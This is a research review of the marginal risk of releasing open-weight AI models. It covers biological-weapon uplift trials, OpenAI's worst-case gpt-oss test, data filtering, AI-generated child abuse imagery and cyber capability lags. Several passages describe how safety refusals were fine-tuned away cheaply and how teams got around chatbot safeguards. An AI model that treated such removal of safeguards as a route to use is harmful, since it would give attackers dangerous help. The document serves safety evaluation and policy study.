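This abuse also existed before open-weight models. People had long used Photoshop for it, and a Telegram bot had used simpler AI techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Defences were already weak because the software ran on ordinary computers and had spread widely. But online platforms could limit the distribution of the images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinated their removal across platforms.

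Open-weight image generators made the abuse easier. Someone can fine-tune one to depict a specific person and share the fine-tuned model, and others can then make images without Photoshop skills. Developers of closed models can block such requests, but users of an open-weight model can easily get around its safeguards. The researchers also point to several real incidents that caused clear harm, evidence they lacked for vulnerability detection.

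The authors see few good defences. Many image generators run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so preventing people from obtaining them is generally not feasible. The authors consider it feasible to act against models made specifically for this abuse and against the distribution of the images. They are less sure about proposed laws, because people can share images anonymously or through encrypted services. Better safeguards in future models would not solve the problem, since people could keep misusing the models already released.

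The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it in either example, but the results differ for two reasons. A software company can use a vulnerability detector to protect itself, while the target of a fake image gains nothing from an image generator. Also, a closed service can often recognise a request to undress a person in a photograph as abuse, but it cannot easily tell whether a request to check code is malicious. Closed models therefore protect much better against image misuse, which makes the marginal risk of open release larger.

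### How seven earlier studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues also used the framework to assess earlier research. They chose one study for each of seven misuse vectors. A study qualified if it analysed the misuse and discussed openness, even if it did not compare open-weight models with anything else.

For cyberattacks, they chose *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a report that covers several risks. For the other risks, they chose Hazell (2023) on spear phishing (fraudulent emails tailored to the recipient), Musser (2023) on disinformation, Gopal and colleagues (2023) on biological weapons, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) on scams with cloned voices, Lakatos (2023) on altered intimate images, and Thiel and colleagues (2023) on child sexual abuse material. The table shows which steps each study addressed.

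| Study | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Evidence of marginal risk | Ease of defence | Uncertainty and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazell | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Seger and colleagues | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Musser | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Gopal and colleagues | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Ovadya and Whittlestone | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
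| Lakatos | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Thiel and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Six of the seven analyses were incomplete. Most described their threat clearly, but four gave no evidence of marginal risk. Hazell did not examine whether AI-written emails could get past the protections built into email services and operating systems. Musser showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write but did not estimate the cost of distributing it. Propagandists also have to maintain fake accounts and avoid moderators, and Kapoor and colleagues think this probably costs far more than the writing. Seger and colleagues discussed malicious software in broad terms, without specifying who would create it or comparing open-weight models with web search or closed models.

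Thiel and colleagues covered every step of the framework. For instance, they measured how common computer-generated images already were on forums for abuse material, and considered possible defences and their weaknesses.

Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong. Hazell may be right that language models will make spear phishing worse, but the study alone does not show that open-weight models increase the risk. The review found a lack of evidence, and a missing comparison does not show that the risk is low or that open release is safe.

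The review has weaknesses. One study cannot represent all the research on a misuse vector, and the researchers who proposed the framework both selected the studies and graded them. They used a checklist written after the studies appeared, although they explain every score in an appendix so that readers can disagree. Their own analysis of vulnerability detection might not get full marks for evidence either, because it relies partly on the absence of known misuse, and misuse of open-weight models is hard to observe.

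By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk. But in November 2026, Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with the relevant baselines.

### What the framework leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not determine whether a developer should release a model. It has no method for weighing marginal risk against marginal benefit, and it does not account for what society loses if a developer keeps a useful model closed. In the fraud example, a marginal risk of $100,000 might be acceptable for a model that helps thousands of doctors, but not for one that slightly improves on an existing chatbot. Even if the risk is acceptable overall, the people who lose money to fraud may not be the ones who benefit from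 the model.

Tse and colleagues tell developers to weigh added risk against added benefit but give no formula for doing so. They expect people to reach different conclusions about the same model because their circumstances and tolerance for risk differ.

The framework also covers only known risks. An analyst has to name a threat in the first step and so cannot assess a misuse nobody has thought of. This matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because an open-weight release is permanent.

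The authors concede that coordination is another limit of the framework. To reduce the number of fake intimate images, for example, developers of image generators would have to work with social media companies and with sites such as Civitai, which hosts customised models. The framework can help identify such opportunities, but it does not give these companies a reason to cooperate.

The paper defines marginal risk in terms of intentional misuse, so accidents are also outside its scope. Tse and colleagues include accidents in their framework. One of their concerns is that a flaw in a popular open-weight model can spread to the many products built on it.

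Kapoor and colleagues also exclude the possibility of AI systems taking over from humans, which they call "speculative" in a footnote. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it more likely than closed release does, and they say they will add it if such evidence appears. People who consider loss of control the most serious danger from AI could therefore accept every marginal-risk estimate in the 2024 paper and still oppose the release of a very capable model.

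## Biological weapons and the measurement of uplift

For biological weapons, most evidence about marginal risk comes from experiments on uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than without it. Real attacks are too rare to provide this evidence. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) cites a database of more than 209,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Of these, 36 involved a biological weapon, and their median death toll was zero.

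### How researchers measure uplift

In a typical experiment, researchers randomly divide people into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use only the internet, and the other can also use an AI model. If 10% of the first group and 15% of the second succeed, the model has made success 1.5 times as likely. Without the internet-only group, researchers couldn't tell whether participants needed the model or would have found the same information through a search engine.

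The result also depends on who takes part. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares the path to causing harm to a ladder. Each person starts with some of the rungs, AI supplies others, and the person cannot reach the top while an essential rung is missing. A model that explains basic biology may help a novice a lot and a virologist not at all.

Researchers can ask people to write a plan, which shows what they know, or to do laboratory work, which also requires manual skill and judgement, such as recognising whether cells look healthy. People usually learn these skills by practice or from a mentor. The cheapest method is a benchmark, which puts questions to the model without human participants, so it measures the model's knowledge but not whether a novice can use that knowledge.

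As in the fraud example, a comparison with web search measures the whole effect of AI. To isolate the effect of publishing the weights, researchers would need another group using a closed model with its safeguards on. The best-known trials did not make that comparison.

### The first studies, all on paper

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on open-weight models and biological weapons. At a hackathon at MIT, the team asked 17 people to find out how to obtain the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic. They chose this virus partly because immunity to related strains makes it unlikely to spread today. Participants had one to three hours, and their knowledge of biology ranged from none to graduate level. They sent openly malicious requests to both the ordinary chat version of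 Meta's Llama 2 70B and a version that other developers had fine-tuned to ignore its safety training.

The ordinary model almost always refused to help, while the modified one nearly always tried, and all but one participant found the modified model much more useful. Nobody obtained all the necessary information, though one person came very close. Removing the refusals cost about $200. The team estimated that renting the computing power to train Llama 2 70B would cost $3 million to $6 million.

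Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic viruses, however well developers safeguarded the models. Their experiment supports the claim about safeguards but cannot show uplift, because participants could also search the web and no group used the web alone. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues found no evidence of marginal risk in the experiment. Gopal's team acknowledged that public sources contain enough information to map out several ways of obtaining the virus.

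Two studies published in early 2024 included a group that had only the internet. At RAND, a US research organisation, Mouton and colleagues formed 12 teams of three researchers, who played attackers. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two unnamed chatbots from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each person could work up to 80 hours.

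Four experts graded the plans for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility, all on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers multiplied the two grades and took the square root, so that a serious weakness in either would pull down the combined score. A plan with 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations received 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 2.88.

Plans from the internet-only teams averaged 3.52, and those from teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30. Chance could easily explain this difference. The experts rated no plan satisfactory. A team's makeup seemed to matter more than its tools. An additional team skilled at getting around chatbot safeguards wrote the best plan, but Mouton and colleagues attribute its biology score mainly to careful reading of academic papers. Two other additional teams with little knowledge of biology or chatbots came last and third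 from last, although both had a chatbot.

One of the chatbots refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web. This makes the result less relevant to open-weight models, because people can remove those models' refusals. The other chatbot answered more readily, but the teams using it averaged 2.96, compared with 3.64 for the teams using the first. They may have scored lower because they had to check the chatbot's mistakes. Neither average differed significantly from that of the internet-only teams.

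The second study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group used only the internet, and half also used GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 had a special version that did not refuse. Everyone completed five written tasks covering different stages of creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points for biologists and 0.25 for students.

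OpenAI reported that neither gain was statistically significant. Because it had compared many outcomes, which makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance, it applied a stricter standard to each. In a footnote, it said the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy. The biologists may have gained more because their model never refused or because they knew what to ask, and the study's design makes it impossible to tell which. Their version of GPT-4 also more closely resembled an open-weight model without refusals.

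Both studies had other limitations, and Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nobody should treat their findings as conclusive. RAND itself later published a paper with a very different message, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025). It called for better benchmarks of whether a model can guide someone through the key elements of success, and warned that benchmarks alone might not prevent a catastrophe.

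### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Written answers don't show whether a person could do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in the largest trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a lesson in using AI, but no scientific instruction. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the models' usual filters for dangerous content.

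The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus common in gene therapy, not a dangerous one. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The judges did not know which group a sample came from.

| Measure | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
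| Core tasks, researchers' assumption beforehand | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, prediction by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks, actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, participants who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, far fewer than anyone had expected. AI seems to have helped people grow cells. The difference between the two groups on this task narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance among all participants, but met it among those who attended regularly. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

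The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. Combining all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. They devised this combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure chosen in advance.

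Hong and colleagues also looked at why models that score well on biology benchmarks helped so little. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do laboratory work teaches more than reading about it. Many participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty percent of those with AI never uploaded a picture to it, but people who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

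### What a null result can show

A study can fail to find a difference because there is none or because it had too few participants to detect it. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few people finishing, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but weak evidence against a doubling. RAND compared only 12 teams, so its result rules out even less.

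A small uplift might matter for a weapon that could kill very many people. OpenAI makes the related point that the usual statistical tests guard mainly against false alarms, whereas a missed danger could do far more harm in this field.

The trial may also have been easier or harder than a real attempt. The researchers supplied a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, but an attacker might have more time, helpers or scientific training. The trial included no trained biologists, and a model that does little for beginners could still save a trained biologist months.

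The age of the models is another limit. In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its high-risk level for biology (Fortune, 2025). A month later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having reached that level. OpenAI defines the level as giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they already have, that enables them to create known biological threats.

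Independent tests also show how much models' knowledge has advanced. In April 2026 SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its biology filter switched off. The model scored higher than every human expert on tests of biological knowledge, but its results on longer, practical computer tasks were less conclusive.

Decisions like OpenAI's are consistent with the trial because they are precautions rather than measurements of uplift. A company can reasonably take precautions when it cannot exclude a danger, even if an experiment has not demonstrated one. Anthropic, for instance, tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Opus 4 was one of the models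 in the laboratory trial, and novices who had it completed the core tasks no more often than those without AI.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing power but could not train an equally good model from scratch.

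The team first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, while its general abilities stayed intact. The team then trained it on biology questions and on using a web browser to answer them.

The human trials had used web search as their baseline, but Wallace and colleagues compared the modified gpt-oss with other AI models. These were a version of OpenAI's closed o3 without refusals and three open-weight models that people could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, but its lead was mostly small. The main exception was a new test of finding faults in laboratory procedures, on which it did significantly better than the other open-weight models. In separate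 tests with SecureBio, it scored about as well as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability that open-weight models already offered, and released it. The comparison probably overstates that addition, because the team trained gpt-oss to be dangerous but didn't do the same with the rival models.

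The comparison with o3 may instead understate the risk that gpt-oss adds. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what a determined attacker could extract from the closed service, but o3's real safeguards might block most such attempts. The tests also measured what the models could do alone, and the laboratory trial showed that such scores can be a poor guide to whether a novice would succeed. Wallace and colleagues themselves caution that a developer should also consider the total risk, since many small increases could add up to a large one.

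### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

If people can easily remove refusals, a developer might instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss by filtering hazardous material and cutting several biology datasets by about half. The effect was disappointing, because gpt-oss still performed about as well on biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored similarly on general tests and had not had its biology data reduced in the same way.

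O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, filtered more aggressively. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data, mostly web text from DataComp-LM.

The filter first searched each document for terms on a list associated with dangerous biology. The team kept the documents that contained fewer than two of these terms, about 91% of the pretraining documents. The strictest version of the filter deleted all the rest. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

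To test the result, the researchers used questions about harmless facts that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and also used a version without a list of choices. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge and reasoning did not noticeably suffer.

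O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps, but the models still had far less of this knowledge than the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, is applied after training to scramble a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

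However, these attacks were small compared with those OpenAI imagined. Each took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, so the experiment does not show how well the models would resist someone with a thousand times as much computing power. The team also tested only fairly small models. A model like Kimi K3, with over 400 times as many parameters, might work out some of the missing facts from others it had learned.

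A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies. When the researchers included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model probably adds little then, because an attacker who can find the passage can also read it. That argument is weaker if the attacker can find a technical paper but needs help to understand it.

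Filtering may be less reliable for specialised models trained on biological data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge can persist in their internal layers, where common techniques can recover it. For general language models, filtering is still one of the few safeguards that remain after someone downloads the weights. But developers have to filter the data before pretraining, so filtering can't change models people already have.

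### Tests of open-weight models in 2026

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and US government bodies that test advanced AI models, examined Kimi K3 within a week of its launch. Their report, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), concerns cyberattacks and does not determine K3's biological risk. CAISI, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, considered biology when it tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI. According to NIST, GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of the US models used for comparison.

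SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 open and closed models from ten developers. Refusal rates on dangerous questions ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and no open-weight model came close to the highest rate. Such tests show how much help a person can get from an unaltered model, but not how much a determined attacker could get after fine-tuning it.

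An open-weight model's underlying ability therefore matters more. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, four months after the laboratory trial ended. Anyone can now download a model that is probably more capable than those the 153 novices used, so the trial's result is no longer a reliable guide to what a novice could do with an open-weight model.

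## Sexual imagery, where open models added clear harm

Researchers can examine harm that AI-generated sexual images have already caused, but they have to estimate AI's contribution to biological attacks from experiments because such attacks are so rare. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found that open-weight image generators posed considerable marginal risk of harm from sexual images. Several members of the group had a stake in open models, so a bias against openness is unlikely to explain the finding.

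The abuse takes two main forms. Some people make sexual images of a real person, usually a woman or girl, without their consent. Others make child sexual abuse material, which may show a real child or an invented one. The two overlap when teenagers fake nude pictures of their classmates.

### Why publishing the weights made a difference

Once someone has adapted an open-weight image generator to depict a particular person, others can keep using the adapted version on ordinary computers. In *Harm without limits* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse material online and works to remove it, describes one such case. Someone abused a girl when she was between three and eight years old, and pictures of the abuse spread online. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have used those pictures to train models that can make new images of her, and have offered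 the models as free downloads.

A person who runs a model at home also avoids any provider that might notice the abuse. The IWF calls open-source models "the tool of choice" for offenders who make this material. Its analysts have seen advice on dark web forums against using cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and some forums ban members who try to use them. Forum users worry that a provider could keep records and identify them. This is unusually direct evidence about marginal risk, because offenders have compared the two options themselves and prefer the one without monitoring.

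The evidence on adult victims is less complete. Lakatos's 2023 study of websites that "undress" people in photographs found that the sites had tens of millions of visitors, who needed no technical skill to use them. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the study showed that open-weight models were driving the growth of these services but did not compare those models with closed models or Photoshop.

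### What Stanford and Thorn found on abuse forums

The Stanford Internet Observatory, a separate group from CRFM, published the first of two studies on this subject in June 2023. It worked with Thorn, a nonprofit that fights the use of technology to sexually exploit children. The study, *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023), examined what had made realistic abuse images possible and how to limit the harm. Kapoor and colleagues later graded the study's risk analysis as complete.

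The study found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums it examined. Most of these images came from Stable Diffusion and models based on it. The small share meant that the problem was still at an early stage, but the study also identified harms that do not depend on AI images outnumbering photographs:

- Offenders can use pictures of abused children to make new ones, which victimises the children again.
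- Someone caught with real photographs can claim that a computer made them.
- Moderators and police have to sort through lifelike fakes to find real children who need help.

AI images also weaken an important defence. Online platforms recognise known abuse images by comparing their digital fingerprints with a list, but a newly generated image's fingerprint is not on it. A watermark could help identify the image, but users of Stable Diffusion had already disabled watermarking in their copies.

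Stanford Internet Observatory's *New report finds generative machine learning exacerbates online sexual exploitation* warned that the problem would probably get worse unless many organisations intervened. The study itself predicted that images indistinguishable from photographs would soon be common. That has largely happened. The IWF reported in 2026 that its analysts could often tell an image was artificial only because they recognised the victim and knew the event had never happened.

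### How Thiel searched LAION-5B

The first study had assumed that image generators produced abuse images by combining separate things they had learned from other pictures. The second, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023), investigated whether the training data also contained abuse images.

He searched LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion links to images on the web, with text describing them. It came from LAION, the German nonprofit that also helped to build RedPajama. Stability AI helped to fund the dataset and used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion.

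Most US institutions may not legally view child abuse images, even for research, as an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database explains. The team therefore never looked at the pictures. It combined several automated methods:

1. A tool called PhotoDNA turned images into fingerprints and compared them with those of known abuse images.
2. The team sent matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection for confirmation.
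3. It searched the dataset for entries that closely resembled the confirmed images.
4. It used other fingerprints and automatic classifiers to find further candidates.

MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that 27 confirmed matches in one segment of the dataset led to 2,773 similar entries for the team to check. Across the whole dataset, the team found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, 404 Media reported. Some came from mainstream social media sites, so excluding obviously criminal websites would not have kept them all out.

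The suspected instances amount to about one in every 1.8 million entries. The study called its count a "significant undercount", in a passage quoted by The Blaze. Fingerprints can match only images that an organisation has already catalogued. It is uncertain how much so few images changed the models. Thiel thought they probably had some influence, especially since pictures of the same victims appeared repeatedly, but he did not test this by training a model without them.

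### What LAION could and could not withdraw

LAION took down LAION-5B and the older LAION-400M, and told Fortune (2023) that it had a "zero tolerance policy for illegal content". In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after comparing its links with lists from the IWF and the Canadian centre. 404 Media reports that LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had found.

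The new version protects people who download it, but it does not change older copies or the models that developers trained on them. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that cleaning an open dataset or stopping its spread is hard when no central authority hosts the images.

Openness also made the discovery possible, because anyone could search the data. Stanford advises developers to compare images with lists of known abuse material while collecting a dataset, before anyone trains on it.

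Even removing every abuse image from the training data may not prevent a model from making new ones if it can combine what it has learned from separate, lawful pictures. A developer would also have to limit the other sexual images, or the images of children, that the model learns from.

### The numbers in 2025 and 2026

In the first half of 2026 the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as child sexual abuse material, 40% more than the total of about 4,500 for all of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026), an article on the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, adds that girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts had recorded age and gender.

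Videos have increased even faster. The IWF found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. It placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most serious category under UK law, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos it saw that year.

AI-generated material still appears in a small share of child sexual abuse reports. The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse material of all kinds in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) puts the number containing realistic AI-generated material at 491, up from 193 in 2024. That is about one report in 640, although a single report can cover many images.

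British children are also reporting more fakes of themselves. Report Remove, a service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of these images may come from ordinary editing software.

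These counts are a rough guide to the amount of abuse. The IWF expects the true total to be higher because it cannot see models and images that people keep offline or share through encrypted networks. But its counts can also rise because analysts search more or because one person produces a large batch. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators make large sets of images of the same child.

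The published totals also do not show which model produced each image. They show that AI-generated abuse imagery is growing, but the claim that open-weight models are responsible for much of it depends on the Stanford study and on what IWF analysts see offenders using.

### Closed services have made such images too

People can still abuse a model hosted on a company's servers if the company's safeguards are weak. In January 2026 the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X after people used Grok, xAI's hosted chatbot, to make sexualised images of real women and children. The IWF has also found AI-generated abuse images on chatbot websites, and criticises companies for launching image tools without adequate protections.

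As in the fraud example, such failures reduce the marginal risk of releasing an equally capable open-weight model. But a company that hosts its own model can tighten safeguards for every user at once and give records to the police, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do for copies on other people's computers.

The difference matters most for offenders who want to stay anonymous. A teenager who targets a classmate may care more about convenience and use whichever app is easiest. In South Korea in 2024, networks on Telegram circulated thousands of sexual deepfakes involving more than 200 schools and universities, as well as the military. More than 80% of those arrested were teenagers. In the hands of such offenders, a hosted service with weak safeguards may be as dangerous as a downloadable model.

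Some hosted services exist because of open release. The IWF points out that "cloud-based" describes where a model runs, not whether its weights are public. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight image generator, put it behind a website and charge for access. Harm from such a website should count as part of the risk of open release if its operator could not have built it with a closed model.

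### Rules for platforms and new laws

Websites that host models can remove those made for abuse without removing general-purpose image generators. Civitai, Hugging Face and Stability AI were among the companies that helped Thorn produce *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which recommends child-safety measures for developing, deploying and maintaining models. Civitai banned models made to depict real people in May 2025.

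Such rules make abusive models harder to find, which probably deters casual users. They have less effect on committed offenders, who exchange models and training images in closed communities. The IWF reports that some discussions where offenders share models have attracted tens of thousands of views.

Lawmakers have taken different approaches to the models and the images:

| Jurisdiction | Models designed to make child abuse images | AI-generated child abuse images |
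|---|---|---|
| UK | Adapting or distributing them is a crime | Illegal, whether realistic or not |
| US (federal law, as of March 2026) | No law explicitly bans them | Production is a crime if the image depicts a real child or is legally obscene |
| EU (as of March 2026) | Proposed ban under negotiation | Proposed directive would cover them explicitly |

The British law targets models designed for abuse, so a general-purpose generator remains legal even if someone could adapt it. The UK has also moved to let approved bodies, including the IWF, test whether AI models can produce abuse material. Such tests had been legally risky for developers because making the images is a crime. Campaigners want the government to require companies to build systems that cannot produce such material. In October 2026 the IWF was still urging the EU to act.

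US law is more complicated because the Constitution protects speech. A federal district court has ruled that purely private possession of AI-generated abuse material may be protected, though production is not. This makes it harder to prosecute someone who keeps such images at home, where open-weight models are also hardest to monitor.

The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, covers adults as well as children. The law makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The law can limit how far an image spreads, but it does not regulate the models and does little about images that people make but never publish.

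South Korea went further than the US after its 2024 crisis. It outlawed even possessing or viewing sexually explicit deepfakes, and raised the maximum sentence for making or sharing them to seven years.

### When marginal risk counts against release

People who favour open models often argue that a release adds little marginal risk. By the same test, open models added clear harm in the case of sexual imagery. That finding applies to image and video generators, so it is not a reason to withhold a text-only model such as Alpaca or Marin's.

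The developer of a new image generator could reply that offenders already have Stable Diffusion and its successors. This defence is reasonable if the new model is no better at producing realistic images or depicting a particular person. It is much weaker if the model can do something new, such as make convincing video, because offenders who could make only still images would gain a great deal. The IWF's figures for 2025 show how quickly abuse can grow once such tools are available.

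The IWF expects the best closed systems to give an early indication of what offenders will later do with open ones. A developer can therefore look at how people abuse hosted video tools before publishing the weights of a similar model. It should also have an authorised body test adapted versions of its model.

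## Cyberattack ability as open-weight models neared the frontier

In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found that open-weight image generators added considerable risk. They thought open-weight language models added little risk as tools for finding security flaws, provided that defenders kept better access than attackers to the best tools and the balance between attack and defence did not change dramatically. Models at that time could spot a flaw in a short piece of code. Since late July 2026 anyone has been able to download a model that sometimes breaks into a simulated company network by itself.

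Both assumptions depend partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. During the lag, defenders can use a closed model to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a similarly capable open-weight one and remove its safeguards.

### How researchers measure the lag

To measure the lag, researchers test an open-weight model, find the first closed model that did equally well, and count the time between the two releases.

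UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, applies this method to two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks covering separate skills, at levels from a data analyst with little security knowledge to an expert with over ten years' experience. In the second kind, called cyber ranges, the model has to plan and carry out a long attack on a simulated network without human help.

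The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, which Z.AI had released in June. On the narrow tasks it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the main cyber range it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI therefore estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

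Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave a higher estimate of the lag in October. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares models on Epoch's index of cyber ability. GLM-5.3, by then the top open-weight model, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI had reported that the lag in general capability had averaged four months since January.

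*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which also measured general capability, gives the shortest estimate. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, on 4 November, 64 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's score.

| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
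| UK AISI, 2025 | Cyber | Several | 6–10 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best models | 4 months |
| Raschka, at release in November 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

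The estimates differ partly because they measure different abilities. Epoch's two figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind in cyber than in general, and UK AISI's results suggest that these models find long attacks harder than short tasks. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, thinks open-weight models can look strong but sometimes don't generalise as well as the best closed models. UK AISI is more cautious about the results from its cyber ranges, since it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or couldn't keep a long plan going.

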